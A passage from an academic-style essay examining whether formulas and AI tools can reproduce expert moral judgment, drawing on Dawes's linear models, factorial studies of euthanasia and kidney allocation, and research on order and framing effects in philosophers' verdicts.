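Some of the outcomes in this research are themselves judgments, such as the faculty's ratings of graduate students, so the contrast with ethics is not absolute. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that imitation improved accuracy less when the outcome was subjective than when it was objective. The closest parallels to matching a moral expert are two of their medical studies, which used another professional's opinion as the standard. Formulas that imitated 13 physicians' ratings of heart failure matched that opinion better than the physicians did, by 0.08. Formulas that imitated 40 general practitioners' decisions about antidepressants matched it worse than the practitioners did, by 0.05.

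### A good fit without the real factors

A formula that fits an expert's judgments may not reveal the expert's reasoning, as the ellipses in Dawes's table illustrate. The experimenters gave each ellipse three values, for size, shape and grayness, and scored it by multiplying the values in pairs and adding the three products. An ellipse with values 1, 1 and 6 scores 13, and one with values 3, 3 and 2 scores 21, although both sets of values add up to 8. Simple addition is therefore the wrong rule, yet its results correlated 0.97 with the true scores. Dawes called such formulas "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit almost any data too easily.

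The weights can be as misleading as the form. Take two inputs, X and Y, on scales with the same spread. One expert rates cases by 2X + Y and another by X + 2Y, so they disagree about which input matters more. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the correlation between the experts' ratings is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

This is 0.80 when the inputs are unrelated and rises to 0.93 when the correlation between them is 0.5. If the experts' ratings also fluctuate from day to day, it takes many cases to find out which expert has which priorities.

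Dawes reports a rule of thumb that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per input before they predict new cases better than equal weights. By that standard, the Metric of Evil, with 27 inputs, would have needed at least 405 cases, but it had four wars. METHAD, with 20 inputs, would have needed at least 300 cases, but it had 69. The rule comes from regressions on tasks like those in the table, so it is only a rough guide for other kinds of model, but both shortfalls are very large.

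This counts against the claim that a tool needs the factors that really influence experts. A formula with the wrong weights, or even the wrong form, can match an expert well on cases like those used to calibrate it. But Dawes's formulas still relied on knowledge of the subject, because somebody had already chosen inputs relevant to the outcome and knew whether each counted for or against it.

The way researchers collect judgments can also make a formula look better than it is. Dawes's most famous formula, described in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), scores a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. In one study, 28 of 30 happy couples had a positive score and all 12 unhappy couples had a negative one. In a later study, the score's correlation with self-rated happiness was 0.40. In another it was 0.81, perhaps because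 those participants rated their happiness after weeks of counting. One of them decided to divorce after seeing the count. The experts who judged the historical wars for the Metric were given packets of statistics. If those figures influenced their verdicts, a formula based on similar figures would match these verdicts better than those of experts who had thought about the wars in their own way.

### When the inputs conflict

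Dawes's results on weights come with the condition that the inputs should not be negatively correlated. The formula for the two experts shows why. When r is −0.5, the correlation between the experts' ratings falls to 0.50. When r is −0.8, their ratings are uncorrelated, and below that the experts tend to rank cases in opposite orders.

Moral dilemmas are conflicts of this kind, because each option is better in one respect and worse in another. Suppose the river authority from the floodgate example faces six floods. The table gives the north gate's score for each harm minus the south gate's, so a positive number means that opening the north gate causes more of that harm. One formula weights deaths at 0.7 and homelessness at 0.3, and the other reverses the weights.

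| Flood | Deaths | Homelessness | Worse gate if deaths weigh 0.7 | Worse gate if homelessness weighs 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +40 | +20 | North (+34) | North (+26) |
| B | −30 | −50 | South (−36) | South (−44) |
| C | +10 | +60 | North (+25) | North (+45) |
| D | +40 | −40 | North (+16) | South (−16) |
| E | −20 | +30 | South (−5) | North (+15) |
| F | +50 | −30 | North (+26) | South (−6) |

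In floods A to C, one gate is worse on both counts, so any positive weights give the same verdict. In each of D to F, the two formulas give different verdicts. A designer could calibrate a tool on a thousand floods like A to C, match the panel on every held-out flood of the same kind, and still get the opposite verdict from the panel's in D, E and F.

Using equal weights is as much a moral position as using any others. Equal weights produce a tie in D, as they did in every scenario of the REV survey, and make the north gate worse in E and F. Weights matter less when one difference is much larger than the other. If the north gate were worse by 80 for deaths and better by only 10 for homelessness, both formulas would count it as worse.

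Conflicts are also more common among the options people consider than among all possible options. Dawes points out that studies of graduate students include only those a university accepted, which tends to make the predictors negatively correlated, because a student with poor grades usually needed high test scores to get in. Similarly, a commander will probably discard any plan that is worse than another in every respect before consulting a tool, which leaves the comparisons in which weights matter.

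In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on three criteria: stopping an attacker from shooting back, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the criteria, so Hammond and Adelman proposed weighting them equally. The bullet that scored best on this formula was better than the standard one at stopping attackers and less likely to injure, and everyone involved accepted it.

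Dawes presents Denver's choice of bullet as a success for adding up the right variables. But he mentions in a footnote that all but eight of the bullets were beaten by some other bullet on both effectiveness and harm. Any positive weights would have picked one of those eight, but which one depended on the weights. The two criteria for harm were also almost perfectly correlated, so counting all three criteria equally would give harm twice the influence of stopping power. Denver's solution was probably acceptable because the new bullet was better than the old one in every respect, which is impossible in a true dilemma.

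### Carrying the findings over to ethics

Defenders of the analogy can reply that judgment analysis was meant for situations without a known outcome. Goldberg had in mind a psychologist at a suicide prevention center, who rarely learns what became of a caller. He reasoned that if formulas do at least as well as experts wherever researchers can check, they probably do so elsewhere. Ethicists may also give different verdicts on the same case on different days, and a formula would remove that variation even if no one can say which verdict was right.

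Dawes recommends that experts judge the individual factors and a formula combine them, a division of labor that also suits ethics. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their codings did. Ethicists might likewise be good at noticing that a patient is frightened or that a promise is at stake, but poor at weighing ten such things together.

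There is also a moral argument for using formulas. Dawes proposed a points system for dividing fellowship cuts among university departments, and colleagues told him that human judgment could not be systematized. Six months later they adopted such a system because they had realized that cuts based on intuition would be politically and ethically impossible. A public formula treats like cases alike, and people can openly argue about its weights. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further and think experts would often do better to leave high-stakes judgments to a formula simple enough for a child to use, though they grant that discovering the formula takes expertise.

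The most serious objection is that a formula's consistency helps only if what it leaves out is noise, and without outcomes nobody can tell noise from insight. Rₛ falls when an expert is tired, but also when an expert is perfectly consistent in applying a rule that a weighted sum cannot express. Researchers could in principle tell these cases apart by tracing what happened to Goldberg's suicide callers. They have no comparable outcome to check when a formula and an ethicist disagree about a patient who refuses treatment.

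Rules in which the effect of one input depends on another are common in ethics. Weighted sums work well in Dawes's examples because each input counts in the same direction whatever the others are. A higher test score, for instance, is a good sign whatever the student's grades. But a patient's capacity to decide strengthens the case for treatment if the patient wants it and weakens the case if the patient refuses, so no single weight on capacity can be right for both patients. A designer can get around this by replacing capacity with an input that combines it with the patient's wishes, but only after working out how the two interact.

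Dawes's findings support Reed and Jones for routine cases in which most considerations favor the same option. In those cases, a rough list of the relevant factors and whether each counts for or against an option may be enough to match expert judgment. In dilemmas, a designer also needs to know how much weight each factor carries and whether and how the factors interact. A high rate of agreement with experts on easy cases doesn't reveal those weights or interactions.

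## Experiments and surveys that look for the factors

METHAD's training cases contained too few conflicts between benefit and autonomy for it to learn which should take priority. Researchers who write their own cases can avoid this problem by including as many conflicts between any two factors as they like. Most recent studies of this kind are about who should receive a donated kidney, and the participants in nearly all of them are members of the public.

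### What past decisions leave out

Past decisions seem an easier source, since hospitals and courts have records of thousands of them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) used records of 143,821 kidneys from deceased US donors to predict whether a patient would accept each kidney within the first 100 offers. The most accurate model was correct for 81.5 percent of the held-out kidneys. Predicting acceptance for every kidney would have been correct for 65.5 percent.

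Pollack and colleagues point out that records of kidney decisions show what people did, which may differ from what they should have done. They therefore had an AI agent compare 113 of their models' rules with the medical literature and flag any that looked like bad habits. Although accepting a kidney is largely a medical decision, the same problem applies equally to moral verdicts, and ethics has no obvious equivalent of that check, because medical papers can't settle whether a rule that favors parents of young children is a good one.

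Records also omit many of the reasons for a decision. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) reports a transplant surgeon's account of being woken at 3 a.m. and having a few minutes to choose which patient would get a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. The hospital's records would show each patient's medical data and who got the kidney, but not how tired the surgeon was or how the surgeon felt about each patient.

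Even when the records include every factor, the factors may occur together too often for their effects to be separated, as probably happened with the Metric's four wars. If a committee nearly always chose the younger of two patients, and the younger one nearly always stood to gain more years of life, the committee may have cared about youth, years gained or both. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have the same worry about their own survey results. People say that age and health should affect who gets a kidney, but both may be stand-ins for life expectancy. Testing this requires an experiment that varies life expectancy separately.

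### Factorial experiments

In a factorial experiment, researchers choose factors, give each two or more levels, and write a case for every combination of levels. Each level of one factor then appears equally often with each level of every other factor, so the factors are uncorrelated and researchers can measure their effects separately.

They can also measure interactions. Take the earlier problem of a patient's capacity to decide, and suppose that ethicists rate how acceptable it would be to give a treatment, on a scale from 0 to 10. These average ratings are invented:

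| | Patient wants the treatment | Patient refuses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient can decide | 9 | 1 |
| Patient cannot decide | 7 | 6 |

Capacity raises the rating by 2 if the patient wants the treatment and lowers it by 5 if the patient refuses. Its average effect is −1.5. A tool that used only the average would count capacity as a mild reason against treatment, which is wrong for willing patients and far too weak for those who refuse.

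The number of cases grows quickly with the number of factors. Six factors with two levels each give 2⁶ = 64 cases and 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs of factors that might interact. Twelve factors give 4,096 cases and 66 pairs. If participants choose between two cases instead of rating them one at a time, there are 2,016 possible comparisons with six factors and almost 8.4 million with twelve.

Nobody has to judge all of these cases. If researchers assume that factors interact only in pairs, the twelve-factor experiment has 79 quantities to estimate: an overall average, 12 separate effects and 66 interactions. A carefully chosen set of a few hundred cases is enough to estimate them, but the experiment can then no longer detect an interaction among three factors. Researchers can also draw the features of each case at random, as is common in conjoint designs, where participants choose between options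 that differ in several features.

Neither method can discover a factor that its designers left out. Both also vary factors independently, which produces some strange cases, such as a 75-year-old with four toddlers and 40 years to live. People may judge these cases by different standards from the ones they use for real patients, or stop taking the task seriously.

### When may a doctor end a patient's life?

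The French psychologist Etienne Mullet has used factorial experiments to study many moral judgments. His method, functional measurement, comes from the American psychologist Norman Anderson. Participants rate every case, and the researchers plot the average ratings. If two factors add up, one has the same effect at every level of the other, so the plotted lines are parallel. Lines that converge or cross indicate an interaction.

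In a French study from 2005, *Under What Conditions Is Euthanasia Acceptable to Lay People and Health Professionals?*, Teisseyre, Mullet and Sorum asked 221 lay people and 189 health professionals how acceptable it would be for a doctor to end a patient's life. They varied four factors:

- the patient's life expectancy (three days, ten days or a month);
- the patient's request (none, none because of a coma, some form of request, or repeated formal requests);
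- the family's attitude to prolonging care (against, no opinion or in favor);
- whether the patient was willing to donate organs.

This makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 cases. The patient's request mattered most to both groups. Willingness to donate organs mattered least to lay people and not at all to the professionals. Most factors combined by simple addition, but the family's attitude counted for more when the patient could make no request.

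This is close to the research that Reed and Jones called for. The four inputs are facts that two nurses could record the same way, or nearly so, and the results cover both which factors matter and how they combine. The results also favor simple formulas, since a designer could start with a weighted sum and add one input for the family's attitude when the patient can't make a request.

It is less clear whether the participants were experts. Only 36 of the 189 professionals were physicians, while 140 were nurses or nurse's aides, and the researchers recruited whoever was easy to reach. The participants know a great deal about dying patients, but a hospital might prefer a tool that matches its ethics committee. Knowing which factors raise or lower an average rating is also not enough to determine how often a formula would match an individual professional on cases that weren't used to build it.

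### Who should get the kidney?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a procedure for turning opinions into a working model. Researchers ask people which features of patients should affect who gets a kidney and which should not. They remove duplicates and ambiguities, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants to check the list. They then write cases in which the features conflict, fit a model to each participant's choices, and test it on new cases.

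Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues ran an early survey of this kind in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four features that a kidney allocation policy should take into account and four that it should not. Age was the most popular, with 80 people in favor and 10 against, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health problems caused by behavior (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9) came next. Having dependents was far behind (18 to 5), so the team dropped it.

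People answer an open question only with the factors that come to mind. When researchers in a later study asked 20 interviewees about dependents, 12 considered them relevant. Asking what *ought* to matter is also a poor way to find factors that people are ashamed of. If participants favor patients of their own religion but don't admit it, they won't list religion, and the experiment won't test it.

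Freedman and colleagues then gave each of the three remaining features two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people each judged every pair, making 8,092 choices in total.

The team summarized the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile a score p. The probability that a participant chooses patient i over patient j is

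P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Rare | No | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | In remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | In remission | 0.003 |

According to the model, about 81 percent of people would choose the first patient over the second (1 / 1.236).

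The scores also show whether the factors interact. Adding weights in this model amounts to multiplying scores, so if the three factors combined by simple addition, each would divide a patient's score by the same number whatever the other two features were. The divisors vary, from 2.9 to 4.2 for skin cancer, 6.2 to 9.7 for frequent drinking, and 9.1 to 14.3 for being 70, but no feature comes close to reversing its effect.

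That finding comes from pooling the responses of 289 people. If half of them had considered only age and the other half only drinking, both features would still have had some weight in the pooled scores, even though nobody had weighed one against the other.

Freedman and colleagues tested their scores in simulations of a kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The program always arranged as many transplants as possible and used the scores only to break ties. It matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as those with the worst. The results hardly changed when the team replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993. They concluded that the results depended on the order of the profiles rather than the exact scores.

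That conclusion depends on which ties came up. If the program chose between saving the best and worst profiles in the table and saving the two just below the best, the best and worst would win by 1.003 to 0.339 with the original scores but lose by 1.993 to 1.997 with the evenly spaced ones. Choices like this must have been rare in the simulations or made little difference overall. The survey doesn't show which pair people would save, because nobody had to choose between two pairs of patients.

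Experiments can also rule out a suspected factor. Lok Chan and colleagues asked people to choose between two kidney patients, A and B, where B had damaged his or her health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs but had since stopped. In one version B had known the risk, in another B hadn't known but could easily have found out, and in a third B had no easy way of knowing. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which compares these results with language models' answers, reports that 67.6 percent of people chose A, 3.2 percent chose B and the rest left it to chance. What B had known made very little difference to how responsible people thought B was, or to whether they thought it unfair to take the behavior into account.

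Someone choosing inputs from a medical ethics textbook, where informed choice is central, would probably include B's knowledge, but a tool that imitates these participants could leave it out. A related experiment found that a factor can matter for one verdict and not for another. If B had stopped the harmful behavior, people were much less inclined to hold B responsible for missing out on treatment, but stopping had little effect on how responsible they held B for the behavior itself.

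### What a good fit can miss

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans to find out how people reach such verdicts. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, discussed which features of patients should count, and explained which patient they chose from each of three pairs.

Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers they saw. One counted a parent of one child the same as a parent of two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations." Another first compared the years of life a transplant would add, and considered dependents only if those years were close. Some ignored small differences, or gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise alike. A formula with a fixed weight for each child and each year can't represent any of these habits exactly.

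People also had different reasons for caring about the same feature. Some thought a long wait made a transplant more urgent, some thought of what the patient had been through, and others thought it unfair to let anyone jump the queue. These reasons may lead to the same verdict in most cases, but they would lead to different ones if, for example, a patient had waited eight years in stable health. Most participants said that weighing features best described their approach, but they could rank the features only roughly and couldn't give exact weights.

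As with GenEth, people may be wrong in interviews about what sways them. Some participants also confused how they had decided with how they thought a policy should work. But the interviews supplied good hypotheses, and Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model to test them in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. The model transforms each feature, for instance by treating any number of dependents above zero as the same, then adds up the results. How it transforms one feature can depend on the value of another. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person in two earlier kidney surveys, and to simulated people whose rules they had written.

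| Model | Agreement, 15 people | Agreement, 40 people | Agreement, simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

All of these figures are for held-out choices. For real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point better than a weighted sum. Even for the simulated people, whose rules were known to contain thresholds, it was only four points better. Agreement rates alone would give little reason to suspect that thresholds existed.

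The results for one simulated person show why the rates are so close. This person gives a patient one point for standing to gain more years than the other patient, one for having any dependents, and one for having waited more than six years, then adds random noise to the difference in points. When one patient leads by a single point, the noise reverses the verdict 16 percent of the time, so even someone who knew the rule exactly would predict only 84 percent of those choices. Overall, the two-stage model predicted 76 percent of this person's choices, and the weighted sum predicted 74 percent.

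The two models can still give opposite answers in a particular kind of case. Suppose patient A has five children and would gain nine years, while patient B has one child and would gain ten, and neither has waited long. The simulated person gives both patients a point for having children and B another for the extra year, so B usually wins. A weighted sum that gives each child even a moderate weight would choose A. Showing people pairs like this one is a more efficient way to find out which rule they follow than showing them thousands of random pairs, because the two rules usually give the same answer on random pairs.

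Fitted models also have trouble when people's judgments change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, collected kidney choices from 404 people over three to five sessions. Neural networks fitted to one person at a time had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and apparent priorities changed most than for the most stable ones. Stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they were working out what they really cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that no one can tell which from the choices alone, so a designer wouldn't know whether to use the longer list of factors from the first session or the shorter one from the last.

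### Using a flexible model to improve a readable one

A neural network that predicts verdicts well may have picked up something that a simpler formula lacks. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) turns this idea into a method for finding missing factors. The paper uses data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which members of the public decided whom a self-driving car should spare.

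Their readable model gave each type of person a value, added up the values on each side of the road and favored the side with the higher total. Many of the largest differences between such a model's predictions and people's answers are due to chance, which makes it hard to improve the model by looking for the dilemmas where it is furthest off. If the model predicts that 60 percent of people will spare the group on the left, and four of the five people who saw that dilemma did so, the 20-point gap means almost nothing.

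Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the readable model with a neural network trained on the same data. The network's prediction for each dilemma draws on answers to many similar ones, so it is much less affected by the opinions of five people. Where the two models disagree, the readable one is probably missing something, and a researcher can look for what those dilemmas have in common. Here the missing features concerned how the two groups differed as groups, and adding them closed much of the gap between the models.

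This is one of the more promising ways to identify factors, because nobody has to think of them beforehand, but it needs a lot of data and a person to recognize the pattern. In the kidney surveys, neural networks did no better than weighted sums, so the comparison did not reveal the thresholds and interactions that the interviews suggest the weighted sums lacked. Pollack and colleagues had 100,674 kidneys to train on, and their flexible model outperformed a single decision tree, by 81.5 to 78.8 percent. Such a lead is evidence that the readable model is missing something, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing is missing, particularly when each person has judged only a few hundred cases.

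### Priorities that no single case reveals

Some moral priorities concern a whole series of decisions. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that asking people to choose between two options, one case at a time, can fail to reveal these priorities, no matter how many cases they judge.

Suppose an ethicist wants 100 kidneys split about evenly between patients from the north and south of a country, and has no other view about regions. Given any single pair of similar patients, the ethicist has no reason to prefer either and picks at random. An analyst would conclude from these choices that region isn't a factor. A tool built on that conclusion might break every tie by distance from the hospital and send all 100 kidneys north, which the ethicist would consider outrageous.

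The remedy is to ask about rules or batches of decisions as well as single cases. In military planning, a commander might accept each of ten operations separately but object if all ten endangered the same village. None of the tools described so far has an input for what happened in earlier cases.

Flanigan and Si also object to forcing people to choose. Someone who can't decide between saving a parent and saving a thousand strangers is in a very different state from someone who doesn't care which of two objects a trolley hits, but a forced choice records both as a preference. In their simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg added a similar option to their survey, letting participants flip a coin. The REV survey allowed "neither," but its designers didn't ask whether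 people who chose it thought the two actions were equally bad or couldn't decide.

### Inputs that need no moral judgment

For Reed and Jones, knowing the factors is of little use if different users can't record them the same way. They proposed Michael Welner's Depravity Standard as a model for sorting "major" from "minor" violations. The standard is meant for courts that must decide whether a crime is among the worst of its kind. In some American states, that decision can determine whether the sentence is prison or death.

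Welner first went through appeal court decisions and collected intents, actions and attitudes that courts had treated as signs of depravity, such as prolonging a victim's suffering or taking pleasure in it. He then surveyed the public about how depraved each one was. In the third stage, raters use written definitions to check the files of real crimes for evidence of each item.

This moves moral judgment out of the user's hands, since a rater who records that an attack lasted two hours needn't decide how wicked that was. But raters have to infer whether an attacker felt pleasure, and two raters may interpret the same confession differently. The surveys also focus more on individual items than on combinations of them, so they don't establish whether a crime with three lesser signs is worse than a crime with one grave sign.

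Agreement between raters is the obvious test, but it can be easily overrated because raters often agree by chance. Suppose an item is present in 10 percent of crimes. Two raters who each ticked it at random in 10 percent of files would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly on its absence. If real raters agree on 90 percent of files, they have gained only 8 of the 18 percentage points possible above chance, or 44 percent.

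The forensic psychiatrist James Knoll, in *The Recurrence of an Illusion* (2008), rejects attempts to measure evil. He argues that science can't define evil because it is a moral and religious idea with no counterpart in nature. If he is right, no score could show that a crime really was evil. But a list of well-defined items could still predict which crimes people will call depraved, which is all that Reed and Jones's condition requires. They have a more practical problem with Welner's weights, which come from a survey of the public and would need replacing before anyone could claim that a tool matches experts.

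### What an adequate study would need

Of the experiments described here, only the one on euthanasia compared professionals with lay people. Freedman and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, the Moral Machine and both of Keswani's studies relied on the public. The choice of participants may be important. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. They cite another in which kidney specialists put patients' health first and wanted to leave social considerations to policymakers. A tool calibrated to the public might give weight to whether a patient has children, which those specialists would not consider.

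It is also unclear who counts as an expert. Freedman and colleagues say that a real system would need advice from doctors, but they doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. Researchers should therefore state their criteria for expertise, such as five years' service on a hospital ethics committee, before they collect any verdicts. Otherwise they could be tempted to decide afterwards that people who disagreed weren't experts. The REV survey let respondents classify themselves.

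Some of the cases should be real ones drawn at random from a hospital's files, because casebook cases tend to be chosen as instructive dilemmas and invented cases contain only what the people who wrote them thought of. At least two people who don't know the verdicts should independently turn each file into inputs. Experts should judge the full file, so that factors missing from the inputs can still influence their verdicts and show up as errors in the model's predictions.

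Estimating interactions requires the most judgments from each expert. Twelve two-level factors have 66 pairwise interactions, which together with the 12 main effects makes 78 effects to estimate. By Dawes's rule of thumb of at least 15 cases per input, each expert would have to judge 1,170 cases. At the 60 comparisons per session that Keswani and colleagues used, that would take about 20 sessions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in their study, 404 completed three sessions and only 132 completed five, and busy clinicians are unlikely to complete more.

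Pooling the answers of 100 experts would supply enough data, but the resulting weights might not describe any individual expert. Researchers could instead spend three sessions on the twelve separate effects and then about four more sessions on interactions among only the five strongest factors. This would miss any factor whose effects cancel out. In the earlier example, if the patient's capacity to decide had raised the rating of wanted treatment by 5 instead of 2, its average effect would have been zero and the researchers would have dropped it. Interviewing experts beforehand is a sensible precaution, since an ethicist would almost certainly mention that capacity matters most when patients refuse.

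Some cases should appear more than once, so that researchers can tell how much of an expert's judgment any model could predict. Keswani and colleagues repeated six comparisons twice in every session and shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that participants wouldn't recognize the repeats. The final test should use held-out files and experts, plus extra cases on which the rival formulas disagree. If the model matches the experts on invented cases but not on the files, it probably lacks a factor that only real cases contain. If it fails on both, even though the experts judge repeated cases consistently, the researchers have probably misunderstood how the factors combine.

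## How far experts agree with one another and with themselves

Disagreement among experts limits how often a model can agree with them. Suppose that every case in a test is a yes-or-no question on which 80 percent of experts favor one answer, and that each expert judges independently. Two experts picked at random both give the majority verdict 64 percent of the time (0.8²) and both give the minority verdict 4 percent of the time (0.2²), so they agree on 68 percent of cases. A model that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a random expert on 80 percent of cases. As with the panel that split 60 to 40, the model agrees with experts more often than they agree with one another, here by 12 percentage points, only because it never gives the minority verdict.

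When the experts' own verdicts are the standard, this kind of averaging is the only way to outperform them. A designer could get almost the same 80 percent without a model by polling a very large panel. Small panels do worse because their majority sometimes differs from the majority of all experts. In this example, the majority of three experts agrees with a fourth 74 percent of the time, and the majority of five agrees with a sixth 77 percent.

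Two experts would also agree on 68 percent of cases if the profession were unanimous on 36 percent of them and evenly split on the rest. In that case, a model that gave the majority verdict would agree with a random expert on only 68 percent, no more often than another expert would. So the agreement rate between experts isn't enough to tell how well a model could do. Designers also need to publish how the experts split on each case.

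*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports similar numbers from real annotators. Three annotators decided which of two actions was preferable in 100 everyday dilemmas, and pairs of them agreed 65 to 69 percent of the time. Depending on how the disagreements were spread over the dilemmas, the best possible model of people like them might score between 65 and 81 percent. The annotators agreed far more about what would benefit the person in the dilemma. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.92 on that question and 0.32 to 0.36 on the decisions. Recording the benefit more carefully would therefore do little to make their verdicts agree.

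### Order and wording

The majority verdict can also depend on details that no designer would want as inputs, such as the order in which cases are presented. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave hypothetical moral cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups in different orders. Order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other groups', and it even affected the philosophers' principles. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine was endorsed by 62 percent of philosophers who saw the cases in one order and 46 percent of those who saw them in the other.

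For *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), the same researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path. A third case replaces the push with a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

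The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when participants saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it after one of the other cases. This shift, 0.62 standard deviations for both groups together, moved the average from the good side of neutral to the bad side. The average for Push changed little, from 5.5 to 5.2. The philosophers were no less affected by order than the others, though their endorsement of the doctrine of double effect hardly changed this time (59 percent in one order and 62 percent in the other).

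Wording had a larger effect. Participants chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One was certain to save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. (A nuclear accident scenario with different numbers gave similar results, so the researchers combined the two.) Among philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble in the "saved" version and 79 percent in the "die" version. The figures for non-philosophers were 43 and 83 percent.

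These percentages imply that two philosophers who read different versions would make the same choice only 40 percent of the time. A tool whose inputs are deaths and probabilities has to give both versions the same verdict, because those numbers are the same in each. If half of the experts read each version, the tool could match at most 55.5 percent of them, by favoring the gamble. A designer could raise that figure by adding the wording as an input, but this would make the tool worse. Although wording is a factor in Reed and Jones's sense, since it influences experts' verdicts, hardly any expert would want a tool to take account of it.

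To reduce these effects, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about other versions and wordings of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases but were just as susceptible to the effects. Philosophers who already knew the cases, claimed expertise on them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand were no less susceptible. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent rated the two boxcar cases equally bad or good when Switch came first, and 56 percent did so when it came second. The shift for other philosophers was smaller, from 42 to 52 percent, but with only 99 specialists, the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

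The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the effect of wording may be rational, because people might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on answers to the second scenario a participant read. Instead, those answers moved toward the ones people gave to the opposite wording. Their case that reflection doesn't help is weaker, because a hospital ethics committee can discuss a patient for much longer than 15 seconds, and its members can point out each other's inconsistencies.

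Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested whether ethicists are less prone than lay people to five effects of this kind. In one case, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make the noise. Some had read that it would save the swimmers, others that it would kill the fisherman. The wording significantly influenced lay people but not ethicists, and Horvath and Wiegmann count this as a genuine advantage for the ethicists. The evidence for that advantage is thin, because Wiegmann accepted, in reply to a question from Schwitzgebel, that the result would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The difference between the two groups across all five cases was not significant either.

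The disease wording again had the largest effect, and it influenced the ethicists too. Neither group judged their own actions differently from someone else's, although earlier researchers had reported this bias in philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can predict by reflection alone which irrelevant details will sway ethicists. A designer therefore has reason to present some cases in two wordings and two orders before calibrating anything.

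### Consultants and committees with the same case

A medical advisory system such as METHAD has to match the judgments of people who advise hospitals, and these people disagree about realistic cases too. In one survey, 154 people at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation said what they would recommend for seven imaginary patients in a persistent vegetative state. Most respondents were members of ethics committees. They broadly agreed about only one patient, for whom 93 percent recommended stopping all life-prolonging treatment. That patient's written instructions and family both favored stopping. No respondent followed the patient's written instructions in every case.

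The consultants' recommendations also varied with the family's wishes, the law, concerns about resources, and whether they would want treatment themselves in that condition. A tool can take the family's wishes as an input, but even a complete description of the case would not include the consultant's own preference. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that philosophy experts' judgments about free will similarly varied with their personalities. Such disagreement would remain even if researchers had identified every relevant fact about the cases.

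When researchers sent the same end-of-life case to every clinical ethics committee in Norway, the committees reached different conclusions. They had interpreted the medical facts differently, and some did not know enough about the law. Better information could remove such disagreements, so a designer should settle the facts and the law before treating a committee's verdict as a moral standard.

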